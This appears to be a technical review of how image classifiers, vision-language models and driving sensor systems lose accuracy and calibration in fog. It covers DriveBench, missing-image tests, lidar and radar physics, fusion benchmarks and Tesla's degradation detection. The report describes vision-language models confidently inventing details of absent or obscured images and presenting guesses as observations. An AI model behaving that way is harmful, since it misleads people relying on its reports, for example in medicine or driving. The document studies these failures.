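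Training can reduce a network's confidence on noise. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and trained the network to give every category equal probability on them, which lowered its average confidence on noise to 10%. But its average confidence on photographs of rooms, which belong to none of its ten categories, only fell from 73.8% to 73.5%. A network trained this way may therefore still give high confidence on foggy images.

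### Newer architectures

Ovadia and colleagues' image tests used only convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and let every patch influence every other. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families, including vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which also has no convolutions.

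On ImageNet-C, calibration still generally got worse as the corruption became more severe, but more slowly for those two families than for the others, both before and after temperature scaling. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated on badly corrupted ones. This differs from what Ovadia and colleagues found when they doubled the filters in their networks, perhaps because Minderer and colleagues compared a much wider range of sizes and designs.

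More training data did not explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one convolutional network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECEs on clean images were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. The researchers suspect the architecture matters more, though they didn't isolate the cause.

They also caution that comparing models by ECE can be misleading. In one family, the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. In a test where a model could abstain for a fixed penalty, an 8-point advantage in accuracy outweighed a 0.9-point advantage in ECE at every abstention rate up to 70%.

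The ReLU theorem may also matter less for vision transformers, which usually contain layer normalisation. This rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, and *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that one such layer is enough to keep a network's behaviour stable far from its training data. However, a stable output can still have high confidence.

### Large pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

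Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on clean images. All three were first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, which implies an average confidence of about 77%. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

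On ImageNet-C, the ECE of the older models rose with severity, as in 2019, while that of the three newer models fell. Corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in every model in the study, but the newer models were underconfident on uncorrupted images, so the shift at first improved their calibration. The shift was also smaller than in the older models. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even on severely corrupted images, while some of the others ended up slightly overconfident.

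This makes temperature scaling riskier for the newer models. An underconfident network needs a T below 1, which raises its confidence on every image. Suppose a network has 82% confidence and 90% accuracy on clear images, so correcting it takes a T of about 0.68. In fog it has 73% confidence and 70% accuracy, so its confidence happens to nearly match its accuracy. The correction raises the foggy confidence to 81% and widens the gap from 3 points to 11. Hekler and colleagues measured this effect in EVA, where temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5.

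This robustness also depends on the kind of image. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. This time the ECE rose along with the error rate in all four. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from extensive training on similar images, not from the architecture. This fits poorly with Minderer and colleagues' finding that the amount of training data hardly mattered, though that finding concerned clean images and a single family of networks.

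*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models on satellite images with added sensor noise, motion blur and cloud, which is the closest of the three to fog. Cloud and noise reduced accuracy sharply, while blur reduced it only a little. Almost every model was overconfident. The overconfidence grew as the images got worse, and it was greatest where accuracy was lowest.

The same study offers a possible explanation. It compared the models' internal representations of clean and corrupted pictures on a similarity scale that reaches 1 for identical patterns. The similarity was about 0.82 in models pretrained on satellite images and about 0.61 in models pretrained on ordinary photographs. If the representation barely changes, the small classifier that reads it will give much the same scores, and so much the same confidence, as on a clean picture. This stability is useful when the representation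 is still right, but here accuracy had collapsed, so the stability kept confidence high when confidence should have fallen. The comparison covers only a few models, and the similarity measure ignores the overall strength of the signals, so it cannot be used to test the shrinking that Kang and colleagues describe.

A good image classifier's confidence no longer has to become wildly wrong as ordinary photographs get worse. The best large pretrained models are reasonably calibrated on ImageNet-C, on average over its corruptions, and some are too cautious on clean images. In both recent studies, though, corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy, and outside everyday photographs the models were often overconfident. Neither study gives a figure for fog alone, and the models that Hekler and colleagues call current date from the early 2020s.

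Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling for applications that need reliable confidence. The choice of model is reasonable, but temperature scaling is doubtful for a camera that has to work in fog. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because an older network misclassifies them, their correction methods raised ConvNeXt's ECE. A developer who cannot tune on foggy images may do better to leave the model underconfident in clear weather and accept some unnecessary caution.

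## Vision-language models shown degraded or missing images

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list of categories. A vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about a picture in words, so it could reply that the fog is too thick to tell. Whether it does depends heavily on how the question is worded.

### How a vision-language model reaches an answer

Most VLMs combine two networks. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), typically one for each small patch. A language model takes these vectors and the words of the question, calculates a probability for every possible next word, picks one, and repeats. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the model's confidence.

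The language model has usually learned from vast amounts of text before it processes any images, so the question alone makes some answers more likely. Suppose the question asks what a car in the front camera is doing, and from the text alone the model assigns 90% to "going ahead", 5% to "turning left" and 5% to "turning right". If the picture is clear and 50 times as likely with a left turn as with either alternative, "turning left" rises to 72%. In fog the picture might be only 1.2 times as likely with a left turn, so "going ahead" falls only to 89%. Real VLMs don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but their training rewards similar behaviour.

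"Going ahead" is a sensible guess in that fog, but a VLM may present the guess as an observation, for instance by adding that the car is facing forward. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training can encourage this because it rewards the correct next word. When the text is enough to predict the answer, a model can ignore the picture without penalty.

### DriveBench

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve VLMs on road scenes with a benchmark called DriveBench. The models were GPT-4o, nine open models and two with extra training on driving data. The 1,261 questions covered perception (what is around the car and how it is moving), prediction (what to watch for next), planning (which actions are safe) and behaviour (the car's own speed and steering).

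Xie and colleagues tested each model on clean images and under 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, rain, darkness, a dirty lens and failed cameras. The fog is a random cloud pattern blended over the image, much like ImageNet-C's. In a final condition, they replaced every image with a black one, so that only the text carried information.

The table shows accuracy on 200 perception questions about whether an object is going ahead, turning left or turning right.

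| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0% | 50.0% |

"Going ahead" is the right answer to half of these questions, so a program that always gives it scores 50%. LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer every time. With clean images, GPT-4o scored only nine points above 50%, while people scored 93.3%. Most of the models therefore had little visual accuracy to lose, so their steady scores are not evidence of robustness. Two models scored well below the 33% expected from random guessing. They may have declined to choose an option, which would have been the right response to a black image, but accuracy alone can't show whether they did.

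The questions also gave hints. They named the camera and the object's coordinates, and something near the centre of the front camera is probably a vehicle travelling the same way. Xie and colleagues checked this with the smaller Qwen2-VL by drawing a red box around the object instead of giving coordinates:

| How the question identified the object | Clean | Fog | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 59.0% | 59.5% | 56.5% |
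| Red box | 56.0% | 52.0% | 50.0% |

With black images and no coordinates, the model gave the constant answer. Adding the coordinates alone raised its score by 6.5 points, more than adding clean images to the coordinates did. The source dataset was even more imbalanced before Xie and colleagues rebalanced it. A model trained on that dataset scored over 90% on perception questions with its visual features set to zero.

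The scoring also helped hide the problem. GPT-3.5-turbo, which cannot process images, graded the answers out of 100 using written descriptions of the scene. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score without images on the open-ended prediction and planning questions. Advice such as keeping a safe distance suits almost any road, so a model can give it without seeing the image. In one example, the larger Qwen2-VL answered "going ahead" with and without the image and scored 75 both times, including 10 of the 15 points for awareness of environmental conditions.

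People's average perception score fell from 47.7 to 38.3 when the pictures were corrupted, while GPT-4o's went from 35.4 to 35.3. A correct answer without an explanation earns 50 on this scale. The human test used only a small sample of scenes, but the drop suggests that the corruptions removed information people had been using.

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that driving systems built on VLMs withstand most sensor corruptions better than systems without a language model, though still inadequately. That advantage may be real, but showing how much of it comes from the cameras would require a test with black images.

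### Newer models with no image at all

Asadi and colleagues asked newer models 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, without attaching any pictures. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the non-existent images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmark testing, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

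The invented details did not simply reflect what is most common in the world. When Gemini 3 Pro was repeatedly asked to diagnose missing medical images, it often answered "normal", but more often it named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma.

Across six established benchmarks, four models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. That figure includes answers that were right by chance. On the benchmark MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with images and 48% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 25% expected from random choice among four options from both scores lowers the share it kept to 45%.

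Engineers can handle a missing image more easily than a foggy one. Before the model receives the question, ordinary software can check whether an image file arrived, but a foggy image would pass that check.

### Fog measured in metres

In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added fog to 1,000 everyday photographs, thickening it gradually until nothing was visible. They used the standard fog formula, with distances estimated by a separate network. A red box marked one object in each picture, and five small open models (2 to 5 billion parameters) had to identify it from four options. They chose the wrong options so that common objects were no more likely than rare ones to be correct. Always picking the most common category would score 29%.

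Results for Qwen3-VL-2B show the pattern. The last two columns come from separate runs that added a fifth answer option, either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know".

| Visibility | Correct | Confidence from probabilities | Confidence stated in words | Chose "I cannot tell" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
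| 31 m | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% | 3% |
| 16 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 2 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

At 2 m visibility the model's answers are guesses, yet its confidence is 81%. Base rates could justify the earlier "no person, 97%", but they cannot justify this, because no category is correct much more than a quarter of the time. Three of the other models had average confidences of 68 to 84% at 2 m. The fifth, SmolVLM2, had low confidence even on clear images.

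In moderate fog, Qwen3-VL-2B's confidence still helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve for this distinction was 0.98 at 62 m and 0.89 at 16 m, but only 0.53 at 2 m, which is barely better than chance.

Fauzan and Surya also matched ImageNet-C's five fog severities to the visibilities that would cause the same loss of contrast. The typical values ran from 110 m down to 55 m, and none of the five severities changed any model's accuracy by more than five points. DriveBench used similar fog, which may therefore have been too thin to test how models respond when almost nothing is visible. These thresholds don't transfer directly to roads, because the typical scene was only about 14 m deep and a driver needs to see much further. That depth is also an estimate that nobody checked against real distances. Larger models may also behave differently.

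### Whether a model admits that it cannot see

In DriveBench, GPT-4o's perception accuracy fell by 9 points and LLaVA-NeXT's by 14 when the question mentioned the fog in the image, partly because models began replying that they could not determine the answer. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the models recognise the corruption when the question mentions it. However, the word "fog" might make a model more likely to decline to answer whatever the image shows. Describing some clear images as foggy would have tested this.

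The second approach, asking models to identify the corruption, gives better evidence. For weather and lighting, GPT-4o was right 57% of the time and the smaller Qwen2-VL was right 77% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 62%, although it answered "going ahead" to every perception question.

Giving the models an option to decline worked even better. At 8 m visibility, four of Fauzan and Surya's five models chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" on 85 to 97% of questions, compared with 1 to 4% on clear images. The wording mattered a lot for Qwen3-VL-2B, as the table shows, but hardly at all for Gemma-4-E2B. SmolVLM2 chose "I cannot tell" on 96% of clear images, so the option is useless for that model.

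Asking Qwen3-VL-2B for a confidence figure didn't help. Even with a prompt to give a low figure if the image was too unclear, its stated confidence at 2 m averaged 96%, higher than with the ordinary wording.

The models did worse on yes/no questions. In the thickest fog, they answered "no" to almost every question such as "Is the boxed object a bicycle?" The four models that had used the "I cannot tell" option sensibly on the earlier questions chose it on at most 10% of yes/no questions at 8 m, and their average confidence at 2 m was 92 to 100%. These results suggest that in thick fog the models would confidently answer "no" to "Is there a pedestrian ahead?", which is a natural question to use in a car.

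*Seeing without Looking* (2026) found the same drift towards "no" in LLaVA. The model never answered "unknown", and the share of objects it missed rose from 8% in normal pictures to 22% with about half of the picture blacked out, 39% with three quarters blacked out, and 100% with no picture.

Large models have this problem too. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B never refused a question about missing images. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions. A model that refuses one kind of question about a missing image may therefore still invent an answer to another kind.

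### Guessing, generous benchmarks and unused information

Three explanations are in play, and they account for different parts of the results.

The models guess from common patterns. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models without images answered "0" to every question in one task and "3" to every question in another, and scored 51% and 43%. Asadi and colleagues suspect that models also pick up subtler cues in the questions when they proceed as if the image were there. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried, though the instruction may just have changed how the model reasoned.

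There is very strong evidence that models can score well on benchmarks by guessing this way. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outperformed every leading VLM they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on a benchmark about diagrams, and attributes this to wording that gives away the answer and questions that need only general knowledge.

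Some attempts to filter out questions answerable without the image remove too many. Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models answered correctly without its image, which removed 75% of MMMU-Pro. Even three models guessing independently at random among four options would remove 58%.

Poor benchmarks explain the high scores but not the high confidence. When Fauzan and Surya used better-balanced answer options, accuracy in thick fog fell to chance, as it should, but most of the models stayed confident.

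The remaining explanation, that a VLM fails to represent how bad the picture is, seems the weakest of the three, at least as a general account. A model that can name the weather, or that chooses "too unclear" mainly when the picture is unclear, must have some internal information about image quality. More often, the model seems to have this information but use it only when the question calls for it. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) offers related evidence from two open models. A simple linear formula applied to their internal signals could be used to detect when the models were answering from an invented image, while a comparison method that used only the question's text could not. An engineer might be able to build a warning from such signals, though the study did not test fog.

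Qwen3-VL-4B, the largest model in the fog study, did lower its stated confidence from 95% on clear images to 61% at 2 m, though that is still far too high. Xie and colleagues had a VLM identify the type of corruption and choose a restoration program before a separate detector searched for objects. With restoration, one detector's score rose from 16.9 to 41.3 in snow but only from 40.6 to 41.3 in fog, and a second detector did slightly worse in fog.

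A more general safeguard is to run the model with and without the image and compare the answers. Asadi and colleagues report that a system of heart-imaging models built around such checks stopped describing missing images entirely and kept its diagnostic accuracy. On a road, a single matching answer would be weak evidence that the model ignored the image, since most cars really are going ahead. The evidence would be stronger if the answers to many questions hardly changed without the image.

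## Cameras, lidar, radar and thermal imaging in real fog

Running a vision-language model with and without its image can show that its answer did not depend on the image, but this test cannot recover what fog has hidden from the camera. Another sensor may still detect it, so experimental self-driving cars often add lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and radar, which measures them with radio waves. Some also carry a thermal camera. Combining the readings into one judgement (sensor fusion) should help most when fog weakens some sensors much more than others.

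### What fog does to each sensor

In fog, a camera loses contrast and picks up scattered light, as the standard fog model describes. The model fits measurements in real droplets reasonably well. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, photographed three test targets in a fog chamber at a visibility of 50 to 60 m. Beyond 9 m, the targets' brightness followed the model. At closer range, the car's headlights did not fully light them.

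A lidar fires a pulse of near-infrared light and times the echo. The pulse crosses the fog twice, so an echo from distance R keeps exp(−2βR) of its strength, the square of the fraction that reaches a camera. When visibility is 50 m (β = 0.06 per metre), an object 25 m away keeps 22% of its contrast in a camera image, while its lidar echo keeps 5% of its strength. For an object 50 m away, the figures are 5% and 0.25%.

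In the model that Bijelic and colleagues use, the greatest distance at which a lidar still detects an object is

d_max = ln[(L + g)/n] / (2β)

where L is the strength of the echo in clear air, g is the lidar's adjustable gain and n is the noise floor. With their values for one lidar (g = 0.35, n = 0.05) and a bright target (L = 0.9), the range at 50 m visibility is about 27 m. In the chamber, fog this thick or thicker limited real lidars to about 25 m. A stronger laser helps little, because doubling L + g adds less than 6 m.

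Fog droplets also reflect the lidar pulse. If their echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar registers a false surface in mid-air. In Bijelic and colleagues' simulation, these surfaces appear where half the light is left, which is 12 m ahead of the car at this fog density.

Many lidars output only the two or three strongest echoes in each direction. *Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this discards the object's echo. The researchers parked up to three cars 10 to 20 m from a lidar that records the whole returning signal, and released artificial fog in between. In the hardest condition, where the fog typically removed more than 60% of the echo's strength, the object's echo was among the three strongest peaks in only 34.9% of the directions that hit a car. As with the motion detector's comparator, later software cannot recover what the peak selection discards.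 The researchers marked where the echo should have been even when the signal had no peak there, so recording the full signal would not recover all of the other 65%.

Car radars commonly work at 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 mm. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) gives the size of fog droplets as 1 to 40 µm, so radar waves are at least a hundred times longer than the droplets and lose almost no energy to them. *L4DR* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counted the lidar and radar points in *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022), a dataset of about 35,000 frames from drives in seven kinds of weather. Lidar returned markedly fewer points in bad weather, while the number of radar points showed no clear link with the weather.

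Radar's weakness is its low resolution. The radar on Bijelic and colleagues' car had a resolution of 1°, or 0.9 m at a distance of 50 m, which is wider than a pedestrian. Radar signals also bounce between surfaces and create false points. Weather can still affect radar too, and *K-Radar* shows snow building up on the front of the radar as well as on the camera and lidar.

A thermal camera detects the same kind of radiation as a passive infrared detector, so it also works best in fogs of small droplets. The thermal camera on the same car could distinguish temperature differences of about 0.1°C. The contrast of a person 10°C warmer than the background falls to that level after about 1,600 m of the lighter radiation fog in Ryerson and Peck's estimates, but after about 150 m of heavy advection fog. The practical range is shorter because a distant person covers very few pixels.

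### Training without fog

Bijelic and colleagues ran the founding experiment on combining these sensors in fog. They drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland over four weeks in February and December 2019, and recorded 1.4 million frames. Of these, they labelled about 5,500 in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog (visibility under 1 km), 1,000 in dense fog (under 100 m) and 4,000 in snow or rain.

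Frames recorded in dense fog are hard to collect because, even in foggy regions, visibility drops below 50 m at most about 15 times a year. A thousand frames also cannot cover all the ways fog combines with darkness, dirt and snow. The researchers therefore trained their network only on clear weather, by day and by night, and kept the foggy frames for testing. To prepare the network for sensor failures, they switched off sensors at random during training.

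The network has separate branches for a colour camera, a lidar, a radar and a gated camera, but does not use the thermal camera. A gated camera fires a laser flash and opens its shutter after a short delay, so it misses most of the light that nearby droplets scatter back. Each sensor's readings form an image from the colour camera's viewpoint, and the branches exchange intermediate results at several stages. At each exchange, the network multiplies every sensor's signals by weights between 0 and 1, which it calculates from the entropy of the readings.

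### Entropy as a measure of information

Entropy measures how varied a set of values is. For a patch of 16 × 16 pixels it is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of the pixels that have the value i. The result is in bits. If every pixel has the same value, H is 0. If half have one value and half another, H is 1. These examples use the dark coat and pale wall from the fog model:

| Patch of 256 pixels | Entropy |
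|---|---|
| Even grey, no noise | 0 bits |
| Half coat (40), half wall (100), in clear air | 1 bit |
| The same coat and wall at 100 m in fog (197 and 198) | 1 bit |
| Detailed surface with 64 equally common values | 6 bits |
| Nothing but fog, with noise of 2 brightness units | about 3 bits |
| Nothing but fog, after the camera amplifies that noise fivefold | about 5 bits |

Fog usually lowers the entropy of a camera image because it squeezes many brightness values into a few. If fog reduces a detailed surface from 64 values to about nine, the entropy falls from 6 bits to about 3. A network that gives less weight to low-entropy patches will rely more on other sensors.

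The last two rows show how this can go wrong. Random noise has high entropy because it is varied, so a dark or foggy image with its gain turned up can look nearly as informative as a clear one. False lidar returns scattered through the fog could have the same effect. The second and third rows show that entropy also ignores how far apart the values are. Low entropy is ambiguous too, because a clear view of an empty sky has almost none even when the camera is working perfectly.

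The network learns how to turn entropy into weights, and it may have learned something about noise from its night-time training images. But whenever the researchers switched a sensor off, they set its entropy to zero, so the network had little chance to learn that a failing sensor can also have high entropy.

### Results in clear air and fog

The results are average precision (AP) scores for cars. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the labelled box enough. As testers lower the confidence threshold, the detector finds more cars but also draws more wrong boxes, and AP averages the share of correct boxes over that range. A perfect score is 100. AP does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores.

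Bijelic and colleagues report these scores for cars of moderate difficulty:

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sensors, entropy weighting | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 |
| The same network without entropy weighting | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 |
| Simple fusion at the end of the network | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 |
| Simple fusion at the start of the network | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 |
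| Colour camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| Gated camera only | 62.0 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 |

The full network leads in every column, but its lead over the colour camera shrinks from 9.8 points in clear air to 3.2 in dense fog. On the easiest cars in dense fog, the camera alone is slightly ahead, 87.9 to 87.7. The two simple fusion methods beat the camera in clear air but fall 9 to 10 points behind it in dense fog. They had learned in training that the lidar and the camera agree, which was no longer true in dense fog.

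Entropy weighting added 5.3 points in clear air, 6.9 in light fog and 4.2 in dense fog, so the gain was no larger in dense fog than in the other conditions.

The full network also failed to suppress the lidar enough in dense fog. When Bijelic and colleagues removed the lidar, dense-fog scores rose by 3.8 to 6.3 points, depending on how hard the cars were to detect. In clear air, removing it lowered scores by 0.9 to 2.0 points. The gated camera was more useful in dense fog, where removing it lowered scores by 3.8 to 8.7 points.

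Adding simulated fog to the training data raised the score in dense fog from 81.5 to 84.7 but lowered the score in clear air from 85.6 to 83.9. The researchers think the network learned to rely less on the lidar in general, including in weather where it works well.

### Radar on its own

The radar in that experiment could output at most 100 targets, which partly explains its very low scores. Most radar detectors still receive only the points that passed a threshold, often just a few per object. *RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the full signal, meaning the strength of the echo at every distance, direction, height and speed. It shrinks each frame from 260 MB to 21 MB by keeping the strongest value over all heights and, separately, over all speeds.

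On K-Radar, RADE-Net scored 64.1 for cars, against 47.4 for the dataset's original radar detector. It scored 60.7 in normal weather and 85.4 in fog. The best camera–lidar detector in the same comparison fell from 84.5 in normal weather to 53.3 in fog. For these scores, a detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the labelled one by only 30%. At a 50% threshold, RADE-Net's overall score is 39.0.

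A version trained on all classes did much worse on smaller road users, scoring 5.4 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles. People and bicycles reflect radar weakly, and the dataset contains few of them. A car that relied on this detector in fog would detect most other cars but miss nearly all pedestrians.

### Why scores can rise in fog

The radar scored higher in bad weather, but fog cannot have made it work better. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute the higher scores to differences in the labelled objects and their distances, citing an analysis by Huang and colleagues. In K-Radar, 26.8% of the labelled objects were 50 to 75 m away in normal weather, compared with 22.7% in severe weather. The share within 25 m was 36.8% in normal weather and 40.0% in severe weather.

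The shift is in the right direction but small. Even if a detector found every object within 50 m and none beyond, the shift would raise the share it found by only about 4 points, whereas RADE-Net's score rose by 25. Unless the shift was much larger in the foggy drives than in severe weather as a whole, something else must explain most of the rise, perhaps lighter traffic with fewer cars hiding one another. K-Radar contains only 58 sequences, about eight per kind of weather on average, so a few easy drives can raise a score considerably.

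Bijelic and colleagues warn of the same problem in their data, where both the radar and the colour camera scored higher in dense fog than in clear air. Their dense-fog frames average about 1.8 labelled cars and 0.7 pedestrians, compared with roughly 4 cars and 3 pedestrians across the whole dataset.

Labelling can add to the bias. The annotators worked from the sensor recordings, so a pedestrian whom fog hid from every sensor would get no label, and missing that pedestrian would not lower a detector's score. Thicker fog could remove more of the hardest cases from the test.

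Huang and colleagues use radar to check how hard the scenes are. If weather hardly affects radar, a rise in its score suggests that the scenes got easier. By that measure, the lidar in Bijelic and colleagues' test did even worse than its fall from 57.3 to 25.2 suggests, because the radar's score rose on the same scenes.

Results are even harder to compare between papers. Leitgeb and colleagues list lidar detectors whose scores drop by many points in K-Radar's fog, but Huang and colleagues list one whose score rises from 39.8 in normal weather to 59.8 in fog on the same dataset. The papers use different overlap requirements, but that would not obviously reverse the trend. RADE-Net's 32-point lead over camera and lidar in fog is therefore doubtful, though its gain over earlier radar detectors is more secure.

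Low scores may also come from missing training data. In *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained L4DR, Huang and colleagues' lidar–radar detector, on data without fog or snow. It scored 81.3 in fog, down from 89.7 in the original study. But its score in normal weather was also about 8 points lower, so the lack of foggy examples may not explain the drop. Its score in heavy snow fell much further, from 53.8 to 31.7.

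### A fair comparison

A fair test needs the same scenes with and without fog, and labels from the clear version so that objects hidden by the fog still count. The fog's density must be known, and all detectors must cover the same area of road and meet the same requirement for overlap between detections and labels.

Huang and colleagues came close by adding simulated fog to the lidar readings of another dataset. The table gives AP for cars of moderate difficulty, with visibility by the 5% convention:

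| Simulated visibility | Lidar only | Lidar and radar (L4DR) |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 73.5 | 76.6 |
| 100 m | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| 50 m | 51.4 | 56.4 |
| 30 m | 31.9 | 41.4 |
| 15 m | 8.8 | 26.2 |

On the same scenes, scores fall steadily as the fog thickens. Much of the rise in scores in real fog on K-Radar must therefore come from the choice of scenes.

FogDrive applies the same principle to about 660 simulated drives, each run in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. Panwar and colleagues found that adding radar to a camera and lidar helped at every fog density, and that training a detector on foggy data worked better than cleaning up the images first. The dataset labels only four-wheeled vehicles, so it cannot show how much radar helps detect pedestrians and bicycles, on which RADE-Net did worst.

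Both tests simulate fog without changing the radar readings. The physics supports that choice, but it builds in the assumption that radar is robust to fog, so the simulations cannot test it. Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) make the same choice in *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* because nobody has validated a model of how fog degrades radar. Real paired recordings avoid the assumption, but they are limited to small settings such as Ikeda and colleagues' parked cars and Bijelic and colleagues' fog chamber.

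### When another sensor helps and when it misleads

The argument for fusion is that the sensors fail for different reasons. A lidar gives precise shapes, a radar gets through fog, and a camera can distinguish a pedestrian from a post. Replacing one with another can reduce performance even in clear air, where the score of Yazgan and colleagues' detector dropped from 83.7 to 75.6 when they swapped its lidar for radar. Adding a sensor can improve performance substantially. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added lidar to a camera–radar detector, and its score in K-Radar's fog rose from 66.3 to 87.1.

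The argument against combining sensors is that the system must decide which one to rely on when they disagree. If the lidar detects a surface 12 m ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the car may brake for a patch of fog. If the car is trained to ignore such readings, it may one day ignore a real obstacle that the camera misses. This problem is real, since the simple fusion methods performed worse than a single camera in dense fog.

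Park and colleagues found it with cameras as well. They added a camera to two lidar–radar detectors, L4DR and the older 3D-LRF, and sorted the K-Radar drives by how much of the camera's view snow, rain or fog obscured. The scores are AP for cars seen from above, at 50% overlap:

| Detector | Clean image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
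| L4DR plus camera | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 |
| L4DR plus camera, reliability weighting | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF plus camera | 70.4 | 65.5 | 30.8 |
| 3D-LRF plus camera, reliability weighting | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

The plain camera helped when its image was clear and hurt when the image was obscured. Reliability weighting kept the benefit and removed nearly all the harm.

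To learn the weights, Park and colleagues gave each image one of three labels: clean, mixed or noisy. They then trained part of the network to compare the camera's signal with the lidar–radar signal from the same spot, aiming for a similarity of 1 in clean images and 0 in noisy ones. A small network learned to predict these similarity scores from the image alone, so in use it can estimate how reliable each part of the image is. Parts with a score of 0 still keep 20% of their normal weight.

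Without the labels, the network had to work out the weights from its detection errors alone, and L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4, below the 77.5 it had without a camera. Training with labels has an advantage over using entropy, which counts noise as information unless the network learns otherwise. But it also requires examples of bad weather, which Bijelic and colleagues had tried to do without. An obstruction unlike any in the training images might still get a high reliability score, and the method does not yet estimate the reliability of the lidar or the radar.

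On this evidence, disagreement between sensors is a reason to estimate how reliable each one is, but a weak reason to remove one that still works in fog. Tesla instead removed radar from its cars, so they have to detect camera failures from the camera images themselves.

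## Tesla's system for noticing that its cameras cannot see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. It relies on cameras alone, so when fog, glare or dust degrades their images, the car has no other kind of sensor to check them against. Tesla therefore added a function meant to detect when the images are too poor to rely on and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), calls this function degradation detection and is investigating whether it works.

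Degradation detection is itself a classifier, with two categories that amount to "can see" and "cannot see". It uses the same cameras as the software it is meant to protect, so the same fog can cause errors in both.

### Why Tesla dropped radar

Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone and introduced degradation detection as part of that change, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the current stage of the investigation.

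Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given two main reasons for relying on cameras alone. The first, reported in a 2024 Associated Press article on KQED's website, is that people drive with eyesight alone, so cars should be able to drive with cameras alone. He gave the second in messages to the editor of the news site Electrek, which the site quotes in *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*. Musk wrote that cameras had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar.

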